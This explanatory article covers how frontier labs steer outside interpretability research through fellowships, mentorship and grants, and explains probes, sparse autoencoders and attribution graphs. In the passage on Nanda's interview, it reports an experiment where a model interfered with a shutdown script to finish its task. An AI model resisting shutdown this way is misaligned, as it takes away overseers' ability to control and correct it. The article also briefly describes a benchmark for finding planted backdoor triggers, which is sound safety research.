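# How frontier AI labs influence outside interpretability research through funding and mentorship

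## What interpretability research is and who funds and mentors it outside the labs

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a model's behaviour from its internal computation. Much of it happens inside frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models (here mainly Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI), but universities, non-profit organisations and newcomers looking for a first job also do a good deal of it. The labs pay some of these outside researchers and advise others, and philanthropic foundations fund some of the rest. A lab can therefore influence what people study even if they have never worked there. Researchers disagree about how much this happens and whether it helps or harms the research.

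### What interpretability researchers do

Developers of a large language model design a training process rather than writing the rules by which the model produces its answers. Training produces billions of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model turns one text into another. While the model runs, each layer of the network computes more numbers, called activations. Anyone who has the weights can record the activations, look for patterns in them, and change them to see what happens to the output. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of interpretability research that tries to identify the actual parts and steps of this computation. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) distinguish two approaches: researchers can start from a human concept and look for whatever in the network corresponds to it, or take the network apart first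 and then work out what the pieces do.

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect a chosen property, such as falsehood. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) fed true and false statements about which country a city is in to LLaMA-2, a family of models whose weights Meta had released, and recorded the activations at the end of each sentence. Subtracting the average activations for false statements from the average for true ones gives a direction, and the probe scores a new statement by how far its activations lie along that direction. The direction may track something that only correlates with truth in the training data. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, plain statements separated into true and false along one direction, and the same statements with a "not" in them separated along it with true and false reversed.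 A probe trained on only the plain statements in those layers would tend to get the negated ones backwards.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of a few recognisable features, without anyone naming the concepts beforehand. If x is the list of activations at some point in the model, the SAE approximates it as x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed direction (the feature), each f is the strength of that feature on the present input, and b is a constant. The training penalises errors in the approximation and large values of f, so most f values end up at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any one word or word fragment. The strongest activations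 of one feature nearly all fell on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It was also active on pictures of the bridge, though the team had trained the SAE on text only.

The rewriting loses information, sometimes a lot. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with an SAE's approximation of them. The model then predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

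Steering a model means changing its behaviour by altering its activations while it runs. Anthropic turned up the Golden Gate Bridge feature and let the public talk to the altered model for 24 hours. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* (2024), if a user asked how to spend ten dollars, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

An attribution graph is a diagram of which features led to which others, and to the output, on one prompt. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a sentence to complete about the capital of the state containing Dallas. To draw the graph, they built a substitute for the model out of features and traced which features raised the activity of which others. One path ran from Dallas to Texas, and from Texas together with "capital" to the answer, Austin. They tested this on the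 real model by suppressing the Texas features and switching on California features, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The output changed to Sacramento. They estimated that the method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes.

Interpretability researchers disagree about the field's goal. Some want to reverse-engineer a model as fully as possible, which is called ambitious interpretability, while others practise pragmatic interpretability and try to solve specific safety problems with whatever method works, including methods that don't examine the model's internals. Labs differ on this too. Lindsey and colleagues, at Anthropic, give reverse engineering as their goal, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind tells applicants to MATS, a research training programme in Berkeley and London, that his approach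 is pragmatic. An outsider's work can therefore move toward one lab's preferences and away from another's.

### What an outside researcher needs

Marks and Tegmark worked at universities and studied a model that anyone could download. Anthropic staff produced the SAE, the attribution graph and the bridge demonstration using models whose weights the company does not release. Templeton and colleagues also did not publish the size of Claude 3 Sonnet.

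To do such work outside a lab, a person needs a salary, computing time, a model with open weights, advice from somebody who has done it before, and publications that will help them get their next job. The amount of computing varies widely with the method. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a truth classifier by Bürger and colleagues that reached 94% accuracy on clear-cut test statements using one layer of Llama-3-8B, a model small enough to run on a single good graphics card. SAEs need more computing, because researchers usually train a separate one for each layer, and each typically has more parameters than the layer it describes. The largest open-weight models are hard even to load. In *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), Fiotto-Kaufman, Wallace and Bau surveyed the machine-learning literature and found a growing gap in the study of the internals of large-scale AI. They responded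 with a shared service that hosts the large models and runs other people's experiments on them.

A lab can supply nearly everything on this list, including a stipend, computing, an adviser and experienced co-authors, but not always its own model. Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models. Anthropic does not release Claude's weights, and it tells applicants for its fellowship that they will mainly use open-source models and public APIs. An ordinary API returns text but not activations, so an interpretability fellow at Anthropic will usually study another company's open-weight model, with advice from mentors who mainly study Claude.

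Other funders can replace the salary and the computing fairly easily. The advice is harder to replace, because lab staff have much of the experience of running these methods on the most capable models.

### The four channels

In a lab-run fellowship, the lab selects newcomers, pays them for some months and provides mentors from its own staff. It also suggests the initial topics. In the Anthropic Fellows Program, which more than 200 people have passed through since early 2025, Anthropic has its mentors pitch projects that fit its research priorities, and the fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor.

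Lab researchers also mentor in programmes that no lab owns. The main example is MATS, which supports the fellows while the labs contribute their employees' time. MATS divides its fellows into streams, each led by a mentor or team with its own topics and selection process, and compares applying to approaching PhD supervisors. Mentors therefore have a large say in who is selected. Their say over topics varies. Some assign the direction, while others offer several projects and let the fellow propose another.

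AI developers give grants to people who remain at their own institutions, typically in a university group or a non-profit. The developer pays, and the recipient hires the staff. The applicant also writes the proposal, but for a reader at the company, who can reject it. Under arm's-length selection, the developer gives up that power by paying into a fund run by someone else, who chooses the projects.

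Philanthropic grants come from foundations and individual donors. A foundation's staff choose the recipients, often with outside reviewers, and commonly set the range of topics through a request for proposals (RFP), a public call stating what research the funder will pay for and on what conditions. Labs have no formal role in this, though their researchers may well give advice. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, compiled the review by Sharkey and colleagues on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and his wife Wendy. The review discusses which problems the field might prioritise, and its authors include researchers at Anthropic and Google DeepMind alongside many from universities and non-profits. A foundation that asks experts what interpretability needs will therefore hear partly from the labs.

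### Steering of an agenda

A channel (a fellowship, mentor or grant) steers an agenda if outside researchers would have studied different questions, or studied the same ones differently, without that channel.

Resemblance between lab work and outside work is weak evidence of lab influence. Google DeepMind now uses probes on Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks, and many academics study probes too. But in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) credit linear probes to a 2016 paper by Alain and Bengio, who were at the University of Montreal, so the method travelled from a university to a lab. Labs and outside researchers may also adopt the same method at the same time because somebody has published a good result with it.

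The comparison has to cover the whole field as well as the individual. Suppose ten people apply for a lab's fellowship, five to work on probes and five to work on SAEs. The lab accepts the five who want to work on probes, and the others take ordinary software jobs. Nobody has changed their mind, and every fellow could truthfully say they would have chosen the same topic anyway, but the field has lost five people who would have studied SAEs if they had found support. If another funder would have supported all ten, most of this effect disappears.

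A channel can produce such a change in five ways:

1. The menu of topics offered. A fellow who picks freely from a dozen pitches still picks from what the mentors thought worth pitching.
2. The choice of people. Selectors can favour applicants who already share their taste, as in the case of the ten applicants.
3. The tools and models supplied. Anthropic's fellows released open-source software that draws attribution graphs for a number of supported models. Anyone can now use that method at little cost, whereas a researcher who prefers a different one may have to build it first.
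4. The criteria for money. A funder might require every project to beat a black-box baseline, the best result obtainable without looking inside the model (by prompting, for example). That would favour work with a measurable use over work that aims at understanding for its own sake.
5. The prospect of a job. Anthropic tells applicants that a sizeable minority of past fellows went on to join its staff. Somebody who hopes to follow them has a reason to choose a topic that a hiring team there would value, even if no one at the company ever suggests it.

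Some forms of lab influence are much easier for outsiders to check than others. A call for proposals is public, but there is no record of a student dropping an idea because it would look odd on a job application.

### Influence, independence and diversity

Influence on topics, independence and diversity can each change without the others changing, though people who worry about the labs' role often conflate them. Influence on topics is the part of agenda steering, as defined above, that concerns what people study. Independence is a researcher's freedom to report results and criticise a company without risking money or career. Diversity is how many different questions, methods and models people across the whole field work on.

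Suppose a doctoral student planned to study image models, but a lab mentor suggests attribution graphs and she spends the summer on those instead. The lab has changed her topic, but she has lost no independence if she can publish whatever she finds, including that the graphs fail on most prompts. And if few people outside the labs were making such graphs, her switch doesn't narrow the field and may broaden it slightly.

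Suppose a university researcher who has worked on probes for years continues that work with a developer's grant. He finds that the probes in the developer's product miss attacks in long documents, but he holds the paper back for half a year because the grant is up for renewal. (This weakness is real. Kramár and colleagues published their own finding that probes trained on short prompts generalised badly to long ones.) He is no longer independent, even though the developer has not changed his topic or the range of topics the field studies.

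Research diversity can shrink without any lab's involvement. Twenty university groups on government money might each freely decide that SAEs are the most promising method of the year, and together abandon everything else. In practice, the cause of concentration is harder to identify. Sharkey and colleagues report that the vast majority of mechanistic interpretability work has dealt with just three families of models: convolutional networks for images, BERT-type text models, and GPT-type text models. They do not blame the labs for this. BERT came from Google and GPT-2 from OpenAI, so the supply of models may have played a part. But both were also among the best language models that academics could download at the time, so researchers with no tie to either company had good reason to pick them.

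## The main views on lab influence

People who write about the labs' role in outside interpretability research mostly make one of four claims: that the labs' fellowships, mentors and money build up a young field, narrow it to one school's methods, leave its researchers less free to criticise the labs, or draw too many people into interpretability. The claims are compatible, and several people hold more than one.

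### Lab channels build the field

The clearest case for the labs was made in an argument about jobs. In 2024 MATS published a retrospective on its winter 2023–24 programme, which had 63 fellows (then called scholars). When MATS asked them which organisations they wanted to see at a careers fair, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI came top. A reader who works in AI policy and posts as Akash found this striking. He suspected that most fellows would do more good at a government AI safety institute, at METR (a non-profit that measures what AI models can do) or by starting something new.

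Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied in the comments under the retrospective. He began by saying he was obviously biased as an employee of the company. He limited his claim to the labs' alignment teams, which try to make models behave as their developers intend, and agreed that it would be bad if fellows were going to teams that make models more capable.

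Nanda argued that whoever builds the most powerful AI ought to have an excellent alignment team, so good people have to join those teams. Some alignment research needs direct access to frontier models. MATS fellows tend to be early in their careers, and he expected the labs to be better places to learn, especially engineering, because they have more skilled people in one place. The fellows' preferences also fitted their research. Of the fellows, 44% worked on interpretability, where Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all had teams and the main alternatives were Apollo Research and various university groups. Only 18% worked on evaluations and demonstrations, the speciality of METR and the government institutes. He thought inexperienced researchers would find it very hard to start a successful organisation. Readers voted strongly against the comment, and Nanda guessed that his defence of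 the labs' alignment teams was one of the parts they disliked.

This explains why somebody who already wants to do interpretability would go to a lab, but not why they want to do it. Nanda said he was assuming that fellows wanted to stay in the field they had worked on at MATS, which in his experience was often but not always true. Showing that the labs build the field also requires evidence that these people would otherwise have done less or worse research.

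MATS asked its fellows at the start of the programme what they would most likely have done that winter if it hadn't existed. Twenty-four percent said independent alignment research without a mentor, 21% said a job at a technology company outside alignment, and 13% said taking classes. Only eight people (13%) expected to do alignment research with a mentor. These are guesses by people who had just won a place, but they suggest that MATS gave most of its fellows supervision they would not otherwise have had.

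The programme is good evidence that mentoring builds a field, but weaker evidence that the mentors have to come from the labs. According to figures that Ryan Kidd of MATS gave later in the same discussion, about a third of the fellows had a mentor at a lab. The rest learned from academics, people at non-profits and independent researchers.

Nanda has said that anyone outside a big lab could easily do some kinds of research on a good open model. His example, in an interview that the podcast host Robert Wiblin recorded in July 2025, was an experiment in which a model had ten maths problems to solve and interfered with a script that was going to shut it down. His team suspected a real safety problem. They started with the simplest method available, reading the model's written reasoning, and found that the model was treating the shutdown as an obstacle to finishing its task. When they added a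 sentence to the prompt saying that allowing the shutdown mattered more than finishing the problems, the resistance fell to zero.

The judgement to try the simple explanation before the elaborate one helped here, while the lab's computing and private models made no difference. A beginner may well learn that judgement faster from Nanda than alone, but a good university supervisor could teach it too. The argument that only the labs can help is much stronger for experiments that have to run on the largest models.

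### Lab channels narrow the field

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, made the opposite case in 2023 in a series of posts called the Engineer's Interpretability Sequence. He argued that what he called the AI safety interpretability community did a great deal of research at the time, but that most of it was not very productive and engineers working on real alignment problems rarely used the resulting tools. He also thought the community paid too little attention to neighbouring fields and so kept rediscovering their findings.

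One of Casper's examples is polysemanticity, the safety community's term for neurons responding to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Researchers elsewhere had been working on much the same problem under the name disentanglement, training networks so that each part represents one thing. Casper said that the disentanglement literature had produced several valuable methods for building networks that are interpretable from the start, while the safety community had produced none. When a commenter suggested that two groups using different names for an idea did no great harm, Casper replied that the difference in vocabulary had confused and limited him.

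Another example is research on generating programs automatically, which computer scientists have long studied. Casper thought that the safety community had barely used this work, although reverse engineering a network requires guessing what program it might be running before checking the guess. A commenter objected that prominent figures in mechanistic interpretability had written about how their task resembled reverse-engineering compiled software, and that Nanda had consulted an expert on it. Casper replied that they had drawn an analogy but had not adopted any methods.

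A reader of Casper's *EIS V*, the post on the community's blind spots, gave causal scrubbing as another example. This method tests a claim about what a network computes by replacing the activations that the claim treats as irrelevant and checking whether the network still performs as well. The reader pointed out that the academics Geiger, Icard and Potts had a closely related line of research, and that the safety community didn't seem to be engaging with it deeply. They added that they hadn't looked closely, and that they saw the same habit in their own area, outside interpretability.

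In its narrow technical sense, "mechanistic interpretability" covers any research that finds the causal steps by which a network turns input into output, whoever does it. But a newcomer who searches for papers with that phrase in the title will mostly find work by people who use the label. If their mentor has read the same papers and they have only ten weeks, which is how long the main research phase of MATS lasted, they are unlikely to discover fifteen years of work published under another name.

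It is less clear that the labs cause any of this. Causal scrubbing came from Redwood Research, a non-profit, and Casper criticized a community that includes many people outside the companies. Friends who read the same forum can become insular without company funding. To attribute the insularity to the labs' funding and mentorship, one would have to show that fellows with lab mentors read and use a narrower range of work than fellows with other mentors, and Casper's posts don't include that comparison.

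There is also some evidence that the two sides mix. Casper and Nanda were both mentors in the winter 2023–24 cohort of MATS, so a program that helped spread the labs' methods also included one of their main critics. In 2025 both co-wrote the review by Sharkey and colleagues. The shared paper shows that the groups are talking, but it is weaker evidence about what beginners read in their first month.

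Narrowing would matter most if the favoured methods turned out badly. According to Wiblin's summary of his interview with Nanda, SAEs were the field's biggest bet and haven't lived up to the initial expectations. A field that is also pursuing several other methods can absorb that. MATS says it tries to assemble a diverse set of mentors for this reason. When it had about 60 fellows, it estimated that the whole field of AI safety had about 500 technical researchers, and it worried that by backing too many mentors of one style it "might unintentionally steer the composition" of the field.

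In an interview with Daniel Filan (2023), Casper also discussed a benchmark he had co-developed that would help whichever school is right. It tests how well tools help people find Trojan horses, which are hidden triggers planted in a network to make it misbehave. The experimenters plant the triggers themselves, so they know the right answer and can score any tool, which gives unfashionable methods a chance to beat fashionable ones.

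### Lab channels weaken independence

On 5 May 2024, Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next SAE paper would and would not achieve. Templeton and colleagues released that paper, which included the Golden Gate Bridge feature, later that month. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) praised its "brilliant experiments and interesting insights" but said that it had fallen short of his expectations. He was beginning to worry that "safety washing" might explain Anthropic's recent interpretability work better than practical safety did. Safety washing means doing or publicising research mainly because it makes a company look responsible.

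The argument about independence is that someone outside a company has to be able to check its interpretability claims, if such checks are possible, but the people with the skill to do so are disproportionately those the labs have trained, paid or hope to hire. These researchers might leave a result that is awkward for a lab unpublished, even if nobody asks them to.

One person who replied to *EIS XIII* was content for Anthropic's paper to establish one kind of robustness first and leave others for later, but would side with Casper if the company made no significant progress on the rest within a year. The following year's attribution graphs were some progress, since Lindsey and colleagues tested some of them on the real model, but they were testing a method they had built themselves.

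According to the same reply, independent researchers could run some of the missing experiments themselves, but they could not demonstrate that the method works on a very large model. This makes outside criticism more important but also limits it, because when an outsider shows that SAEs fail on a small open model, the lab can answer that its own SAEs are better.

Casper's own career is a small piece of evidence against the worry. He accused Anthropic of possible safety washing under his own name, and less than a year later he co-authored a paper with several of its staff. But he was a doctoral student at MIT, with a supervisor and a salary that didn't depend on Anthropic, so he had less to lose than a fellow three months into a lab stipend.

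The discussion under the MATS retrospective shows how hard it is to settle this by asking people. Kidd defended the fellows' motives by citing their mentors' ratings of each fellow's commitment to reducing AI risk. The median was 8 out of 10, and 85% of fellows scored 6 or more. A 5 meant that a fellow was partly motivated but might change direction if it became too inconvenient. Another commenter objected that many of these mentors worked at the labs themselves. They had taken the path he was worried about, so their judgement could hardly reassure him.

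Kidd went back to the data and found that lab mentors had been slightly harsher, with an average rating of 7.3 against 8.0 from other mentors. Of the fellows who scored 5 or less, 63% had a lab mentor, compared with 27% of the rest. Across both groups, the share was about a third, the figure used above. Kidd suggested that lab mentors might be more discerning, or might attract more of the fellows with weaker commitment, and thought both explanations were probably true. The commenter thought the second much more likely.

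So lab mentors weren't simply giving high marks to people like themselves. If the commenter is right about the cause, though, the numbers support the critics' view, because they are some evidence that the labs attract people who care more about their careers. None of this answers the commenter's main point, that somebody whose job depends on believing their employer does good is badly placed to judge whether it does.

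Some critics think the problem extends beyond the labs. In the publication Transformer, Ford criticised the AI safety community for its insularity. One reader, who runs an AI safety programme, called the article a sobering critique of the lack of independent review, and agreed that people put too much effort into fast progress within the existing paradigm and too little into checking its assumptions. Even researchers with no financial tie to a lab could be bad at checking each other's work.

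The argument about independence depends on the unstated assumption that good critics would exist without the labs' training. A critic needs both the freedom to publish and the skill to find faults. Suppose a lab trains ten people and eight of them become reluctant to criticise it. The public gains two capable critics if none of the ten would otherwise have learned those skills, but loses eight if all of them would have learned them at a university.

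### Lab channels draw too many people into interpretability

Akash, replying to Nanda, questioned the assumption that the fellows' interests were already fixed. He said MATS has a lot of influence over those interests because it chooses both the mentors and the fellows. He guessed that its mentor pool and selection process gave too much weight to interpretability and too little to governance, including technical governance. He thought people probably want to work at the labs because they like the research there, and also choose that research because they want to work at the labs. Like Nanda, he declared an interest, saying he might be biased because he worked in policy.

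He said he would instead have moved MATS closer to the mix planned at ERA, another fellowship, where two thirds of fellows would work on governance and technical governance.

Kidd replied that MATS had tried to recruit governance or strategy mentors. In summer 2023 it approached seven people, and one was interested. For the two programmes after the winter one, it approached 25, and seven more responded positively. He said the shortage was of mentors, and that other fellowships were already making good use of many potential applicants. This is a reasonable defence of MATS, but it gives some support to Akash's broader point. If willing mentors determine what newcomers study, and many of them do technical research at the labs, newcomers will study technical topics that the labs care about.

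MATS agreed in its retrospective that mechanistic interpretability had been over-represented, featuring in 37% of the fellows' talks. It planned to reduce that share in its next programme in favour of evaluations, scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise models more capable than themselves) and control (ways to stay safe even if a model is trying to cause harm). By the 2025 interview, Nanda had also come to think that mechanistic interpretability was probably too popular relative to other alignment research, though it still needed people. This view is compatible with believing that the labs are good places to learn it.

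Others object more to the research itself than to the proportions. *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argues against trying to reverse-engineer AI systems, which it says researchers have been doing for over a decade. In a discussion about ambition in AI safety that the researcher Dan Braun started (*Dan Braun's Shortform*), one commenter wrote that mechanistic interpretability had probably been pretty bad for the field, because of what the people doing it could have done instead. The commenter wished researchers had adopted the pragmatic approach earlier, or had been far more careful in claiming progress toward ambitious goals. Braun disagreed and counted some mechanistic interpretability among the ambitious work worth having.

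A more suspicious version is that interpretability is popular because it is useful to the labs. The post *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy* claims that interpretability increasingly dominates alignment research, and suggests this is because partly understanding a network could help a company notice where the model is wasting its abilities and so build a stronger one. Researchers who believe they are doing pure safety work might then be making tools for better products.

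The labs have commercial reasons to want interpretability. In an essay urging more work on it, Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, points out that companies can't use opaque models for certain decisions that the law requires them to be able to explain. But this doesn't show that commercial interest caused the field's growth. In a reply to *A Rocket Interpretability Analogy*, one writer argued that a lab's decision to invest in a technique depends heavily on chance before the technique has produced strong results. It may depend, for example, on what appeals to the lab's research leaders and whether a good researcher is free. The writer thought that the prospect of better models explained only a small part of interpretability's popularity. Google DeepMind's decision in March 2025 to give mechanistic interpretability a lower priority is also evidence against the idea that all labs push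 newcomers toward it.

Kidd noted that only 3.7% of the MATS alumni who answered a survey said they were working on making AI more capable. This is relevant to fears about where fellows end up, but it doesn't address the concern in the rocket post that a company can use safety research for other purposes even if the researcher never changes jobs.

People who say that interpretability has too many researchers assume that those researchers would otherwise do something more valuable. Some would, such as a programmer who could study either probes or model evaluations and can switch fairly easily. But someone who enjoys taking networks apart may not want to write policy papers, and a fifth of MATS's winter fellows expected they would have been at an ordinary technology company if the program had not existed. Cutting ten interpretability places might produce three governance researchers, some evaluators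 and several software engineers.

### Where the views part

Much of this disagreement depends on facts about the channels, and four matter most.

The first is who chooses the research question. Nanda treated the fellows' interests as formed before they arrive, while Akash treated them as largely a product of the programme. If applicants arrive with firm plans, keep them, and could have found support for other plans elsewhere, funding and mentorship neither narrow the field nor draw too many people into it. If mentors choose the topics and then choose people who like those topics, funding and mentorship may do both.

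People also disagree about whether funding incentives bias research. Braun said both job and funding incentives were biased against ambitious research. The person who thought mechanistic interpretability had been bad for the field agreed about jobs but not about funding. AI companies, in this view, tend to push people toward the companies' current problems. Funders can also influence research topics indirectly. MATS said its size depended partly on how enthusiastic funders were about its mentors, so a donor who never reads a fellow's proposal can still influence what the next group of fellows studies.

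When a lab takes up or drops a method, outside researchers may do the same, and they may have good reason to if the lab has published convincing results. The critics of narrowing expect researchers to follow labs even when the results are weak, and to abandon promising work when a lab loses interest.

Finally, researchers who depend on the labs may or may not stay free to criticise them, whatever topics they study.

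| View | Who chooses the question | Does money have its own agenda? | Do outsiders follow the labs? | Do they stay free to criticise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs build the field | Fellows, with help from people who know which questions are tractable | Not much; it mainly pays for time and computing | Only when the labs' results are good | Yes, and training makes their criticism better |
| Labs narrow it | Mentors, through the topics they offer and the people they pick | Yes; it favours methods that are already established | Yes, even when the evidence is weak | Mostly, but they tend to miss faults that the whole school shares |
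| Labs weaken independence | Makes little difference | Yes; it makes criticism of a funder costly | Partly, because they hope for jobs | Less so the more they depend on a lab |
| Labs draw too many people in | Whoever selects the mentors, before fellows apply | Yes; it pays for interpretability ahead of neglected work | Yes, in choosing the field as well as the method | No clear prediction |

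## Who chooses the research question in lab-run fellowships

Akash thought that newcomers' interests are still open when they apply. If so, a lab has more chances to influence them through its own fellowship than through a programme like MATS, because the lab selects, teaches and pays the fellows itself. Anthropic describes most of this process in its announcements and adverts for the Anthropic Fellows Program.

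### From application to paper

Applicants first choose a track. USC Viterbi (2026), the University of Southern California's engineering school, listed five for its students in September 2026: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Interpretability belongs to the safety track. Applicants don't need a doctorate, a published paper or machine-learning experience. For the cohorts starting in May and July 2026, however, Anthropic required fluent Python, four months of full-time work and the right to work in the US, UK or Canada.

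Constellation, the organisation that runs the fellows' workspace in Berkeley, manages the applications and interviews. Applicants go through a reference check, technical assessments, interviews and a discussion about research. The advert doesn't list a research proposal as a requirement. It includes an interest in a full-time job at Anthropic among the signs that somebody may be a good fit, and more than 35% of past fellows have since joined the company.

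Successful applicants then hear the mentors' pitches. Anthropic says fellows "choose and shape their project in close collaboration with their mentors", on questions "aligned with Anthropic's overall research priorities". They work for four months and aim to produce something public, such as a paper.

A fellow has some choice of research question, but she can't take the funding and work on an idea that no mentor wants to supervise. Suppose she has read Casper's posts and wants to train a network that is interpretable from the start, as the disentanglement researchers did. If no mentor pitches a similar project, she has to persuade one to supervise hers, and nothing in Anthropic's published terms entitles her to it. If a mentor pitches a project on attribution graphs, she could perhaps shape it into a comparison of the two approaches.

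A first-year doctoral student may not have much more freedom than a fellow, but she has several years in which to drop her supervisor's topic. A fellow has about 17 weeks to choose a project, carry it out and write it up. Many fellows are also new to research and have fewer ideas of their own, so the fellowship gives them a first topic rather than changing an existing one.

That first topic is likely to start from Anthropic's own methods. When Anthropic announced the programme in December 2024, it gave examples of past research in each area and marked those that came from its mentors' work with outsiders. It marked at least one example in each of scalable oversight, robustness, deliberately misaligned test models and AI welfare, but neither of the two interpretability examples, one on probes and one on SAEs.

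Anthropic's announcements and the advert for the 2026 cohorts contain no terms on who owns a fellow's work or whether the company reviews papers before publication. The fellows' contracts may well cover both. If Anthropic could hold back a paper, fellows would find it harder to ignore a mentor's preferences when choosing a research question.

Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, also takes on newcomers through MATS. Johnny Lin, who runs Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, advertised this fellowship in August 2025 in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025). It came with a stipend and help with housing, food and transport. Nanda supervises the fellows but MATS supports them, so Google's priorities influence their research mainly through his judgement of what is worth studying. OpenAI's 2023 graduate fellowship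 was closer to a grant, because it supported students who stayed at their universities. Anthropic has a more direct say in what fellows study than either of the other companies, because its staff write the list of projects and its priorities limit what they can include.

### Growth, and what a place is worth

Anthropic planned to take 10 to 15 fellows for a six-month pilot starting in March 2025. It had completed about a dozen projects with outside collaborators over the previous year, and had concluded that supporting newcomers could speed up progress on its own safety priorities. It also wanted a wider range of perspectives in the field. The programme now lasts four months and runs several times a year. Anthropic has had 200 or more fellows so far, but doesn't say how many studied interpretability.

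Over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship. Anthropic said in the earlier advert that over 80% of fellows in previous cohorts had produced papers. Both figures could be right, because a fellow can produce a paper without publishing it, and recent fellows may not have had time to publish. In a newer advert, which the job site h.careers copied, Anthropic applies the 80% figure to only one of the earlier cohorts.

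*This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* (Rumage, June 2026) reported the same stipend that Anthropic had advertised for the May and July cohorts. Over 17 weeks, this comes to about $65,000. Anthropic also provides about $15,000 a month for computing, or $60,000 over four months, so a place is worth roughly $125,000.

The stipend may have risen since then. The advert on h.careers, for economics and policy fellows starting in January 2027, lists $4,615 a week. Anthropic's announcement for the January safety cohort keeps the computing budget at about $15,000 a month but refers applicants to the job advert for the stipend. If safety fellows receive the same stipend, a place is now worth about $138,000.

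At the older rate, nearly half the value of a fellowship place is computing, which a newcomer would struggle to pay for alone. In interpretability, fellows can use it to train SAEs and similar networks. Once a fellow releases these networks, other people can use them on much cheaper hardware. The best-known interpretability project to come out of the programme depended on this.

### Building an open tool for attribution graphs

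Two fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, built circuit-tracer, a free software library that draws attribution graphs for open-weight models. Their mentors, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, were the first authors on the two papers that had introduced Anthropic's graphs. The programme's first cohort was due to start in mid-March 2025, and Anthropic released the library on 29 May.

Hanna, then at the University of Amsterdam, studied circuits, the chains of steps by which a model does a task, before the fellowship. In 2023 he and two colleagues worked out how GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, recognises that one year is later than another. The fellowship therefore probably didn't persuade him to study circuits, but it may have changed his method and led him to build a tool for other people.

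The method relies on transcoders, which are closely related to SAEs. Each layer of a language model contains an MLP, a block that processes the activations at each word separately. A transcoder predicts an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs the activations it is given. Both use only a few features at a time. Replacing every MLP with a transcoder lets a researcher follow the computation from feature to feature.

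The difficulty is that features don't normally affect each other in simple proportion. A feature's influence on a later one also depends on the attention pattern, which determines how much each word draws on earlier words. Ameisen's answer was to hold the attention pattern and similar parts of the model fixed at the values they take on the prompt. The input to each feature then becomes a plain sum of contributions from earlier ones. In the notation of *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which later applied the method to a model that handles images as well as text, feature s contributes

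A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

to feature t, where a(s) is how active s is and w(s→t) is the strength of the connection between them. These contributions are the arrows in the graph. Whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce goes into the graph as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret.

The library's own paper, *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025), reports that many earlier libraries could train SAEs but only one could find, draw and test circuits of features. Open-source work of this kind had not gone beyond models with 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and users had to put together a dataset and a way of scoring the result. With circuit-tracer, a user types in one prompt, and the library draws the graph and removes the weak connections. The user groups and labels the features that seem to do the same job, and can then alter them in the model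 to test her explanation. The library works on models with up to 14 billion parameters.

The fellows repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Before they intervened, the model gave Austin a 44% probability of being the next word. In layers 16 to 21, they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and raised the California features to ten times their original values. Sacramento became the most likely answer at 30%, and Austin fell to 9%. The small model had also used an intermediate step for the state, so the finding was not limited to Claude.

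Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) explains that the first version of the tool covered Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. The transcoders for Gemma came from Gemma Scope, a Google DeepMind project. Decode Research, the group behind Neuronpedia, put the tool on its website, where anyone could draw a graph without writing code. Much of the project therefore came from outside Anthropic.

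Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that their approach was similar to one that Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda had already used to trace circuits through transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024). That procedure started at one feature, found the earlier features that contributed most to it, kept only the strongest paths at each step, and then merged those paths into a graph.

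### Who used it afterwards

*Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) reports that users had generated almost 5,000 graphs on Neuronpedia two weeks after the release. By August the total had passed 7,000, so the pace had dropped sharply. A graph takes a few seconds to make, and many of the early ones probably came from curious visitors.

Other research groups' work is better evidence of uptake. Anthropic's staff spent a lot of time helping these groups understand the method and implement it properly, which Lin counted as one of the best things about the release. In August 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and other researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Decode Research, EleutherAI and Goodfire published a joint report, *The Circuits Research Landscape*. It describes several replications of the method and compares different transcoder designs. Four teams had shared the training and testing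 of eleven designs.

The replications also raised questions about the method. Goodfire applied it to GPT-2's comparison of years, which Hanna had studied in 2023. One feature was active only when the first year ended in a number close to 11, and it promoted larger numbers and suppressed smaller ones. Another promoted even numbers after an odd one, which does not help with the task. Goodfire considered the method validated but suspected that transcoders might break up a computation differently from earlier techniques.

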